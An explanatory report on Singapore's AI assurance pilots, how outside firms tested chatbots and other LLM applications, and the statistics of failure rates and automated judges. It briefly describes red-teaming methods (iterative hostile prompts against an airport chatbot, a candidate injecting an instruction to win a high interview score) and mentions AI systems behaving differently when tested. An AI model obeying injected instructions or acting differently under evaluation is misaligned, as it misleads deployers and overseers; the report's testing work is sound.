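A company that uses AI but has never commissioned an outside test can start with a pilot, a first test that is limited in time, scope and access and is partly meant to teach everyone involved how to test. Singapore has published an unusually detailed record of such pilots. In February 2025, the non-profit AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It brought together 17 organisations with AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), participants signed up in February, tested in March and April, and presented their lessons in May.

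The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff and five for the public. Nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. The organisers required an outside firm to test the application itself, not only the language model inside it. They limited the programme to technical testing, so nobody checked whether a company had followed its own procedures. They also did not ask for the test results, so the public record shows how the participants tested but very little about how well the applications did.

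### Choosing one use case and ranking its risks

The client first chooses one use of one application. A bank's chatbot, for example, might answer questions about fees, block lost cards and take complaints, but a short pilot that covered all three would probably test none of them well. The client describes the application, its users and the systems it connects to, and the evaluator uses this to write the scope. Writing the scope is harder when the product is unfinished. Standard Chartered, a global bank, asked the consultancy PwC to test a tool that drafts emails to wealth-management customers. Some planned features did not work yet, so PwC could test only the rest, according to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025).

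The client then ranks the risks, using its knowledge of which errors would hurt its customers and the evaluator's knowledge of how such systems tend to fail. Some client-evaluator pairs in Singapore started from a long list of AI risks and rated each one for the application. Others began by asking what mattered to the client and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach often faster, but a client that takes it may have to justify its choices later, so the first is a better fit where regulators are likely to ask about them.

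Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers, was a concern for 15 of the 17 applications. Harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use case were each a concern for nine, and unfair bias and damage to reputation for five each. Security and inappropriate disclosure of data were each a concern for only three, perhaps because most of the applications were for staff.

The client should finish this step with a ranked list of risks to test and a second list of risks that nobody will test. The second list is easy to neglect. Fourtitude, which sells a customer-service chatbot to companies and government agencies, worried that the chatbot might offend racial, cultural and religious sensitivities, give wrong answers, or be unfriendly. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) shows that the evaluator, AIDX, tested only the first of these risks. Someone who heard only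 that an outside firm had tested the chatbot might assume the firm had checked its answers for accuracy.

Participants can also leave out a risk for a poor reason. MIND Interview, a Taiwanese startup, makes a tool that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), security was outside the pilot's scope because employers use the tool internally. But the answers come from candidates, and a candidate could insert an instruction telling the tool to award a high score.

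### Agreeing metrics and thresholds

The client's experts now explain what separates a good answer from a bad one, and the evaluator drafts scoring rules for them to approve. Vague terms cause trouble here. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source documents support an answer or only that they do not contradict it. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a student that students pay no overdraft fee, but the bank's documents do not mention students. The answer would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second.

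The two sides should also agree on a threshold, the score that counts as good enough, before anyone sees the results. MIND Interview's evaluator, Fairly AI, gave the tool identical answers from invented candidates who differed only in sex, race or both. Fairly AI required an impact ratio of at least 80%, a common rule of thumb for bias in hiring. To check quality, it required good answers to score above the mean and bad answers below it. This quality test is easy to pass because a good answer only has to score slightly above the mean.

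Often there is no established threshold for an acceptable result. AIDX measured the share of attacks on Fourtitude's chatbot that succeeded, but the participants found the figure hard to interpret on its own, so AIDX ran the same cases on the underlying model. Such a comparison can show whether the application's safeguards help, but the client still has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable.

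### Building the test data

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data, more than twice as many as had any other problem. The client contributes documents, past records and typical questions. In return it should get the finished test set, or at least a detailed description of it.

Evaluators simulated unusual but innocent use in ten applications, used application-specific data in nine, and did red-teaming in seven, deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. They used standard benchmarks mainly for general risks such as toxic content. AIDX and Synapxe tested a public health chatbot and concluded that fixed or universal test sets do not capture the context of a real application (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025).

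Few clients had usable past records, so evaluators had to invent much of the data. Tookitaki, which sells an assistant that helps financial institutions investigate possible money laundering, had no real customer data to share. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) reports that the evaluator, Resaro, instead created 400 sets of alert data, of which 200 were in English, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 contained deliberate faults such as misspelt names and negative ages. Resaro then compared the assistant's summaries with the facts in the alerts to measure the share of stated facts that were correct (precision) and the share of required facts that appeared (recall). It also sent the assistant's chatbot 300 queries, including requests for forbidden data.

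A client's own examples make invented data more relevant. Fourtitude supplied 68 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in Malaysia, and AIDX applied ten attack methods to each, producing 680 attacks. All of the attacks came from those 68 prompts, so any subject Fourtitude forgot would be missing from the attacks too.

### Setting up access

The client next provides a copy of the application, test accounts and instructions for connecting to it. Ten of the evaluators used their own testing platforms, which they could rarely install inside a client's network in the time available. The client therefore had to open the application to outside requests or send its data out. Five pairs had trouble with the connection's speed or reliability, and five with confidentiality, privacy or security.

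Fourtitude gave AIDX a clear guide to its interface, but AIDX still spent three days on discussions and debugging the connection, compared with one day running the first tests. At Standard Chartered, internal risk reviews and contracts took considerable time before testing could begin. The bank generated the email tool's drafts by hand in its own environment and passed them to PwC, which apparently did not operate the tool at all. This protected the bank's systems, but PwC had to trust the bank to send every draft.

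### Running the tests and checking the scores

While the evaluator runs the tests, the client has to keep the application unchanged and make its experts available. Most evaluators in Singapore used both human reviewers and automated judges. The AI Verify Foundation counts 13 applications that used one and 14 that used the other, but its text and table differ on which is which. Evaluators also used fixed rules for nine or ten applications, such as a program that compares a date with the correct one. When a question has only one right answer, rules are cheaper and easier to inspect than an automated judge.

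PwC turned Standard Chartered's written instructions for the email tool into a checklist. An automated judge then assessed whether each draft met each requirement, such as not promising the customer anything. Human experts scored some of the drafts on the same measures so that PwC could compare their scores with the judge's. Turning the bank's requirements into reliable prompts for the judge took a lot of work, and the experts had little time. PwC also warns that a judge may be biased if it uses the same model as the application, or one from the same family, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

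AIDX asked a human expert to review only the high-risk responses that had received low scores. This can correct scores that are too low, but it cannot reveal failures that the judge missed. The bank's experts should also read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed.

Three pairs had trouble repeating their results, because an application can answer the same question differently each time. Fairly AI ran its scoring several times and used statistics to decide how many runs it needed.

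### Reporting, fixing and retesting

When the first results arrive, the client needs people who can judge how serious each failure is and decide what to change. AIDX discussed its early findings with Fourtitude, then spent three days designing and running extra tests and three more preparing and reviewing the report. The whole engagement took about three weeks.

A report may describe a failure without identifying its cause. Four pairs lacked detailed records of what the application did between receiving a question and answering it. The lesson from Tookitaki's pilot was to build logging into an application from the start, because it is hard to add once the evaluator arrives.

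After the client has fixed the problems, the evaluator should test again with the old questions, to check whether the known failures are gone, and with new ones, to check whether the fix works more widely. The client should reserve time and money for this retest at the beginning, because earlier work can easily leave no room for it. In Singapore, deciding what to test and how took so long that little time remained for running even the first tests.

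### A chatbot at Changi Airport

Changi Airport Group runs AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. AskMax filters each question, looks up airport information, writes a reply with a language model and checks the reply before sending it. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two evaluators tested AskMax.

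PRISM Eval, a Paris company, attacked the chatbot with a tool that writes a hostile prompt, examines the reply and refines the prompt. The tests covered six of the tool's 17 categories of harmful behaviour, including hate, illegal activity and manipulation. An automated judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM sent about 27,000 prompts to a copy of the chatbot. PRISM upgraded its platform during the pilot, and the team had to adjust its scripts before it could finish the remaining categories.

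The number of prompts makes the test look more thorough than it was, because PRISM had built that version of the tool largely for testing language models. The participants wanted future tests to include more techniques suited to a full chatbot with filters. The main measure was the average number of steps PRISM needed to get an undesirable reply, but there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough. PRISM also compared AskMax with plain language models, which are a poor comparison for a chatbot that looks up its answers. So the participants interpreted the results against internal expectations of quality.

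Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, tested for hallucinations (statements the airport's information does not support), toxic language and needless refusals in ordinary use. For each topic, it generated about 100 multi-turn conversations from a snapshot of the airport's knowledge base. One judge split each reply into separate claims and looked for support for each claim there. Two others flagged toxic language and refusals. Guardrails adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its reviewers then checked a sample of conversations from every topic.

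This method can't detect errors in the knowledge base, because both the questions and the answers the judge treated as correct came from it. If the knowledge base listed the wrong opening time for a shop, the chatbot would repeat the mistake and the judge would mark it as correct. To catch such errors, someone would have to compare at least some entries with the shops' real opening times.

The participants changed their priorities midway, after they noticed recurring patterns in the conversations. This is a sensible use of a pilot if the report records the change. Guardrails planned a baseline test, then improvements, then a follow-up test. The AI Verify Foundation published no failure rates and no before-and-after comparison of the chatbot, so outsiders cannot tell whether AskMax improved.

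### Report summaries at a hospital

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, uses a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and to recommend follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a standard open-source measure. Such measures may give every fact equal weight, even though getting the number of polyps wrong can make a summary useless.

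SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the model's reading of reports separately from its recommendations, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). The hospital changed its instructions so that the model listed eight key facts in a fixed format. A program compared these with the facts that medical experts had recorded for about 100 anonymised reports. A second comparison checked the model's recommendations against the experts'. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a program that could derive the correct recommendation from any set of facts. This let SoftServe tell whether the model had misread a report or misapplied the guidelines, without using an automated judge.

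Sometimes the model got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendation alone would count such a case as a success, but the same error could lead to the wrong advice for another patient. The AI Verify Foundation therefore recommends testing the steps inside an application when the stakes justify the extra work.

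The answer key received less scrutiny. SoftServe had planned to check the experts' facts for internal contradictions but did not do so during the pilot. The program containing the guidelines also lacked some unusual cases. Some apparent errors by the model may therefore have been errors in the test. The participants thought 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones. They suggested that the application send uncertain cases to a person and quote the passage behind each fact so that a doctor could check it quickly.

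### How much effort the pilots took

Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. Most used a few hundred test cases.

| Application | Client's time | Evaluator's time | Material tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskMax (PRISM Eval's tests) | About 50 hours, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer | About 50 hours | About 27,000 prompts |
| Hospital summaries | About 30 hours for both sides | Included in the client's figure | About 100 reports |
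| Standard Chartered's emails | About 100 hours | About 520 hours | 20 invented customers at first, more later |
| Tookitaki's assistant | About 30 hours | About 120 hours | 400 summaries and 300 queries |

The number of test cases is a poor guide to the work involved. PwC spent about ten times as long on Standard Chartered's emails as PRISM took to send its 27,000 prompts, and much of the effort went into defining a good email and checking the judge. Computing was cheap by comparison. Tookitaki's pilot cost about 290 Singapore dollars in direct expenses, partly because some models were free to use, and Standard Chartered's cost a few hundred dollars in model fees.

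### How far the Singapore evidence goes

The participants volunteered, and companies that offer an application for outside testing may be better organised than most or more confident in their product. A typical deployer could therefore need more time and find more problems. The testing firms had a reason to make the exercise look worthwhile because they were looking for customers. The organisers, the government body IMDA and its subsidiary, also had a reason, since one of their stated aims was to lay the foundations for a market in AI assurance. They both ran the programme and drew the lessons from it.

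There was no comparison group either. Nobody tested similar applications with in-house staff alone, or followed similar companies that did no extra testing. The evidence therefore cannot show that outside evaluators found more than the deployers would have found themselves, or that the applications became safer. Changi Airport had two evaluators, but they tested for different things, so the pilot does not show whether two firms would reach the same result. That was among the things participants wanted from future standards, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*

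The participants' complaints are more believable than their praise, because neither the firms nor the organisers had much to gain from reporting that 13 of 17 pairs struggled to find test data, or that contracts delayed the work. A new client can reasonably plan for both problems. The figures for hours are rougher because each pair counted its time differently.

### The Sandbox and the Starter Kit

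The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) gives its launch date as 7 July 2025 and describes it as ongoing in May 2026. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation introduce deployers to evaluators, but the programme does not provide a software environment for testing, despite its name. Each deployer chooses an evaluator after commercial discussions. The two then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*.

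AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the original terms, under which results are confidential but participants must publish their methods, thresholds, difficulties and effort. Evaluators may charge for their work, and in 2025 the organisers were preparing to pay part of the fee for some deployers. Singapore's regulators may observe unless a participant objects, but they do not certify the AI application. An applicant must also add to what the organisers already know. That could exclude a bank with an ordinary chatbot, although several later applications were customer-service or internal chatbots.

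By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total probably includes the original 17, since the latest group added 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that helps junior doctors find clinical guidance. Its return is modest evidence that it found the first pilot useful. Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for AI testers in May 2026.

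The Starter Kit is IMDA's voluntary guide to testing applications based on language models. IMDA presented a draft along with the pilot's findings in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) and asked for comments. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a system misbehave. JD Supra's *AI Watch* lists the kit among IMDA's 2026 publications under the title *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. Sandbox participants begin with the kit but do not have to follow it. Under the 2025 terms, the organisers wanted to hear which parts participants considered irrelevant and why.

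In one of the newer cases, the kit left the client to define the faults that concerned it most. ST Engineering, a technology and defence group, has a platform called AGILTrust that analyses news and other media for misinformation. AIDX tested it for two of the kit's risks, undesirable content and adversarial prompts. Standard safety tests look mostly for obvious harm, but ST Engineering was more concerned about alarmist or one-sided analysis. It spent 18 days on the engagement, including about seven defining these faults and collecting examples, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*. AIDX spent 29 days, and human reviewers checked every output. Because AIDX could see only the final outputs, it could not always tell whether a refusal or an empty analysis was caused by the model, ST Engineering's software or the filter around them.

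### Examining how the system came about

Singapore's pilot deliberately left out how companies decide to build an application and how they manage it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a framework that covers both these processes and their results. They use "assurance" broadly, to include advice on improving a system during development as well as an accountable conclusion.

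The framework has four parts. The assessor uses a responsibility matrix to identify who should be accountable for each stage of the system's life, from the first idea to monitoring after release. An interview protocol provides questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system. The assessor uses the answers and the system's data, code and documents to fill in a maturity matrix, which grades the process and the outcome at each stage separately on a four-grade scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The last part is a template for a report with recommendations and one of four overall ratings. One rating is that the assessor had too little access to evaluate the system, so a company cannot get a favourable rating by withholding evidence.

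The researchers tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. Leaders had pushed for the project because they wanted to show activity in AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users properly, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A test of the tool's outputs could have measured its accuracy without revealing this. The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including a user who wanted concrete information about the tool's effects and could not get it.

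Six experts in auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most thought it was comprehensive and usable, but one found it too general, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. In the housing case, a user without a technical background struggled with some of the questions. At both organisations, people had left the project and taken knowledge with them, which is a reason to hold such interviews early.

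This is weak evidence that the framework works, and Kim and colleagues call it exploratory. They applied their own framework to systems that had already been built, one of which was no longer in use, and revised the framework between the two cases. They collected no data on the systems' performance, so they have barely tested the half of the matrix that grades outcomes. PwC, which sells AI testing, also sponsored the university centre that funded the research. Even so, the document-tagging case gives the bank a reason to spend a day asking its call-centre staff and some customers what they need from a chatbot before it pays for hundreds of test conversations.

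### What to settle in writing

Most of the problems that came up in Singapore are easier to deal with in a contract than halfway through a test. The bank and its evaluator should agree on at least six points before the test starts.

| Point | What the agreement should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, instructions, documents and filters under test, and what happens if either side changes anything | PRISM's upgrade to its own platform interrupted the tests of AskMax |
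| Risks left out | Each risk that nobody will test, with the reason | Fourtitude ranked accuracy as a priority, but AIDX did not test it |
| Access | Who operates the application, how many requests it can handle, and which internal records the evaluator may see | Standard Chartered produced the drafts that PwC scored |
| Data handling | Where the data goes, who may keep it and when each side deletes it | AIDX's policy was to delete Fourtitude's test data and results when the project ended |
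| Who sees the results | Whether the bank may show them to its auditor, insurer, regulator or model supplier | The Sandbox keeps results between the deployer and the evaluator by default |
| Right to retest | The price, the deadline and the share of new questions | The first round can use up the time available |

The same document should state the thresholds and carry a date showing that the two sides agreed on them before the tests began. The contract should also say who may rely on the report. PwC and Standard Chartered published their case study with a notice that neither accepts liability for it and that nobody should use it for another purpose. Such a notice is understandable for a case study, but the bank should find out whether the report it is paying for will carry a similar one.

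### What the client should hold at the end

The bank should receive the test data, or a description detailed enough for another evaluator to build a similar set. It may get only a description of the hostile prompts, because some evaluators in Singapore were reluctant to reveal their attack methods. If the evaluator deletes its records when the project ends, the bank needs its copy before then.

It also needs the raw results: every question, the chatbot's full reply, the score, and who or what gave it. With these, the bank's engineers can reproduce a failure and its experts can challenge a judgement they disagree with, which they couldn't do with only an average score.

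The evaluator should list the failures in order of severity, with an example of each and an estimate of how often it occurred. One conversation in which the chatbot revealed another customer's balance should rank above 20 in which it refused a harmless question. The evaluator can propose the order, but the bank should approve it, since the bank knows how each kind of error would harm its customers.

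The report should present its main findings alongside their limits, including the risks nobody tested, the languages and types of customer missing from the data, and any change of plan during the pilot. It should end with next steps, listing the person responsible for each fix, its due date and the test that will show whether it worked. Some failures will have no known cause, and the next step for those may be to improve the chatbot's logging before trying to fix them.

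## What a small sample can show about failure rates

Suppose the bank's pilot consists of 300 test conversations, and the chatbot commits no serious failures, such as revealing another customer's balance. The bank cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero, but it can calculate how high the rate could be before a result with no failures would be surprising. The simplest calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, that they are a random sample of what customers will ask, and that the evaluator recognises every failure. Real pilots rarely meet all of these conditions, and when they don't, the failure rate could usually be higher than the calculated limit.

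### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a conversation contains a serious failure. One conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound, the evaluator sets this probability to 0.05 and solves for p:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such pilot in 20 would have no failures. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, solving the equation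 exactly is better. For example, in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), 20 trials without a failure gave a bound of 13.9%, where the rule of three would give 15%.

If the bank's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a year. A pilot of 300 conversations with no failures cannot rule out thousands of customers seeing someone else's balance each year.

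The same formula gives the chance that a pilot will reveal a failure of a given frequency. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a probability of 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, of appearing at least once in a pilot of 300 conversations. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

| Conversations, all clean | 95% upper bound | Failures per million at the bound | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
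|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |

Sample size also limits what published safety tests can show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the sizes of eight widely used sets of test questions with the number of questions needed to bound a failure rate. Seven were large enough to support a bound of 1%, but none could support 0.1%, because the largest had only 2,100 questions.

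An upper bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. An insurer that multiplied 1% by a million conversations would budget for 10,000 failures, though the actual number is probably lower, perhaps far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can be counterproductive in later calculations, and recommends combining the result with existing knowledge about the rate. In a Bayesian calculation, the analyst starts with a distribution of plausible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Choosing the prior is difficult. If the bank starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after 300 clean conversations is 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone with no information, gives 0.17%. A company that wants a favourable result could also argue for a favourable prior. The bank might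 therefore report the upper bound as its test result and use an openly stated prior to set a budget.

### When the pilot finds a few failures

If an evaluator finds two failures in 300 conversations, the observed failure rate is 0.67%. The usual exact method, Clopper–Pearson, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.4%. The true rate could therefore be as low as about 1,000 failures per million conversations or as high as about 24,000.

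A simpler method that many people learn takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives an interval from −0.3% to 1.6%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit that is too low. If there were no failures, the interval would have zero width, as if 300 conversations could prove that the chatbot never fails. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The bank's 300 conversations are near that limit, but the main problem is that only two of them were failures.

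Comparing two failure rates takes even more data than estimating one. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded six safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and one in 72 under another. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, which includes zero, so chance could explain even this sixfold difference.

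The bank faces this problem when it tests the chatbot again after a fix. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 test questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Two pilots of 300 could show that a particular failure no longer occurs when someone repeats the conversation that caused it, but not that the chatbot fails half as often as before. The bank also can't combine the clean conversations from before and after the fix, because they come from different systems.

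### Test conversations that resemble one another

Evaluators often write a few templates and generate variants of each. Suppose the 300 conversations came from 30 templates with ten variants each. One template might have a customer's husband ask for her balance, with the names, accounts and wording changed each time. If the chatbot refuses the first husband, it will probably refuse the other nine, so those conversations add less information than nine new situations would.

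Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of variants per template, and r is the correlation between their results, which is 0 when variants fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing 300 trials by 5.5 leaves about 55 effective trials, so the rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate near 5% instead of 1%.

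This is an approximation because, as Kaur points out, the design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an average, and it does not strictly convert clustered trials into a smaller number of independent ones. A more careful method, the beta-binomial model, gives each template its own failure rate and puts the bound at about 3.4% for the same 30 templates and the same correlation. If r were 1, there would be only 30 independent trials and the bound would be 9.5%. The bank can't tell which figure is right, because r has to be estimated from failures and the pilot had none. The evaluator has to assume a value for r, preferably one from an earlier test of a similar system, and report it.

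A large test can give much less information than its size suggests when its items are related. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions, all independent. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%. If results for attacks built from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 680 attacks that AIDX built from Fourtitude's 68 prompts would give about as much information as 124 independent attacks.

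Evaluators can learn more about the failure rate by writing more templates. Preparing 300 different situations takes more work than preparing 30, but 30 more variants of an existing template may add almost no information.

### Correcting for an automated judge

So far the evaluator has recognised every failure. Most evaluators in Singapore used automated judges for at least some of the scoring, and such a judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will flag this share of conversations:

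flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction.

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of the conversations. The corrected failure rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. In 300 conversations, the judge would flag 15, of which about six would be real failures and nine would be false alarms. It would miss roughly two other failures. Most of the flags are false because the judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable conversations, which far outnumber the failures.

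The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from conversations that people have also scored. If people scored 50 known failures and 100 acceptable conversations, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from zero to about 8%. The largest part of this uncertainty comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on only 100 conversations.

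The problem is worse when the bank wants to show that failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate, with a margin for uncertainty about the judge. With the judge above, a chatbot that never failed would have 3% of its conversations flagged, and one that failed 1% of the time would have 3.77% flagged. In a pilot of 300 conversations, the difference is about two flags. The paper also finds that adding a large set of judge scores helps only if the judge is good enough. With a poor judge, a small set scored by people gives a more powerful test alone than with the judge scores added.

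For a small pilot, it is simpler to have people read every flagged conversation. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures the judge missed. In the pilot with no confirmed failures, the judge would have flagged about nine conversations, and people would have dismissed them all. Since the judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If the judge caught only 50%, the bound would be 2%.

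A judge's accuracy on one kind of content is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a person about which of 185 responses gave harmful help, while a program that searched for particular phrases missed most of the harmful responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was between 14 and 20 to one when its instructions contained no examples.

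The safety of financial advice appears to be difficult for AI judges to assess. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge responses to about 350 requests. Some requests concerned violence and similar harms, and others concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges were more consistent on violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses in the other group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. Another judge, Command-A, called nearly every response safe, so its verdicts matched across six languages almost 99% of the time, but its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

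The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so it can show inconsistency but not which judge was right. Most of the judges were also small or older models. Even so, the bank has good reason to define "unsafe" and then check its judge on the bank's own conversations about fees and accounts.

The bank should check its judge again after changing the model behind the chatbot. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that one judge's sensitivity and specificity could differ greatly between the models it scored. The denominator of the correction formula, 0.77 for the bank's judge, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. On biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 when the judge Mistral Large scored one model and 0.38 when it scored another. Applying one model's correction to both can make the worse model look like the better one,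 and the error grows as the denominator shrinks.

### Repeated runs of the same question

The bank's chatbot may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Developers can lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness there is in its choice of words, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers vary even at zero. One cause is how a provider groups requests for processing. It would also be a mistake to test the chatbot at a lower temperature than customers will use.

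One run can misrepresent how a chatbot usually answers a question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases, and three runs agreed in 95%. But the majority answer matters less for serious failures. If a question makes the chatbot reveal an account balance one time in ten, the majority answer is safe, and three runs will all be safe 73% of the time.

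In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 82% of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three runs, while a small share produced most of the failures. This suggests running every prompt once or twice, then repeating the suspicious ones many times. The extra runs help engineers understand a failure, but the evaluator must leave them out of the overall failure rate because they come only from prompts that already looked suspicious.

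For estimating a rate, new questions are usually worth more than new runs. Suppose the evaluator asked 100 questions three times each, and the correlation between runs of the same question was 0.5. The design effect would be 2, leaving 150 effective trials and a bound of 2%. Miller separates the variance of an average score into a part due to which questions the evaluator chose and a part due to randomness in the answers:

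variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Running each question more times reduces only the part of the average score's variance that comes from results differing between runs of the same question. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, running every question twice instead of once reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves it.

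A test result can describe either the test questions alone or the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions could have given a different score. The bank wants the generalized figure because its customers' conversations will not be limited to the 300 in the test.

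Reports also need to state what they are counting. As Kaur notes, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If prompts are the unit, the 95% interval is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

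### What the interval leaves out

These calculations cover only sampling error, which falls as the evaluator adds conversations. The interval does not include other errors, which adding conversations does not reduce.

First, test conversations may differ from real ones. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers write in a language that nobody tested. The pilot, which found no failures, puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for the other 95% of customers. If the chatbot failed every time in the untested language, the overall rate could be almost 6%. This is an extreme case, but the pilot has no data to rule it out. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is less of a problem for tests of misuse,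 because most real queries come from ordinary users, and the test prompts may still resemble those that attackers write. Contamination and evaluation awareness can also make a system behave differently in a test.

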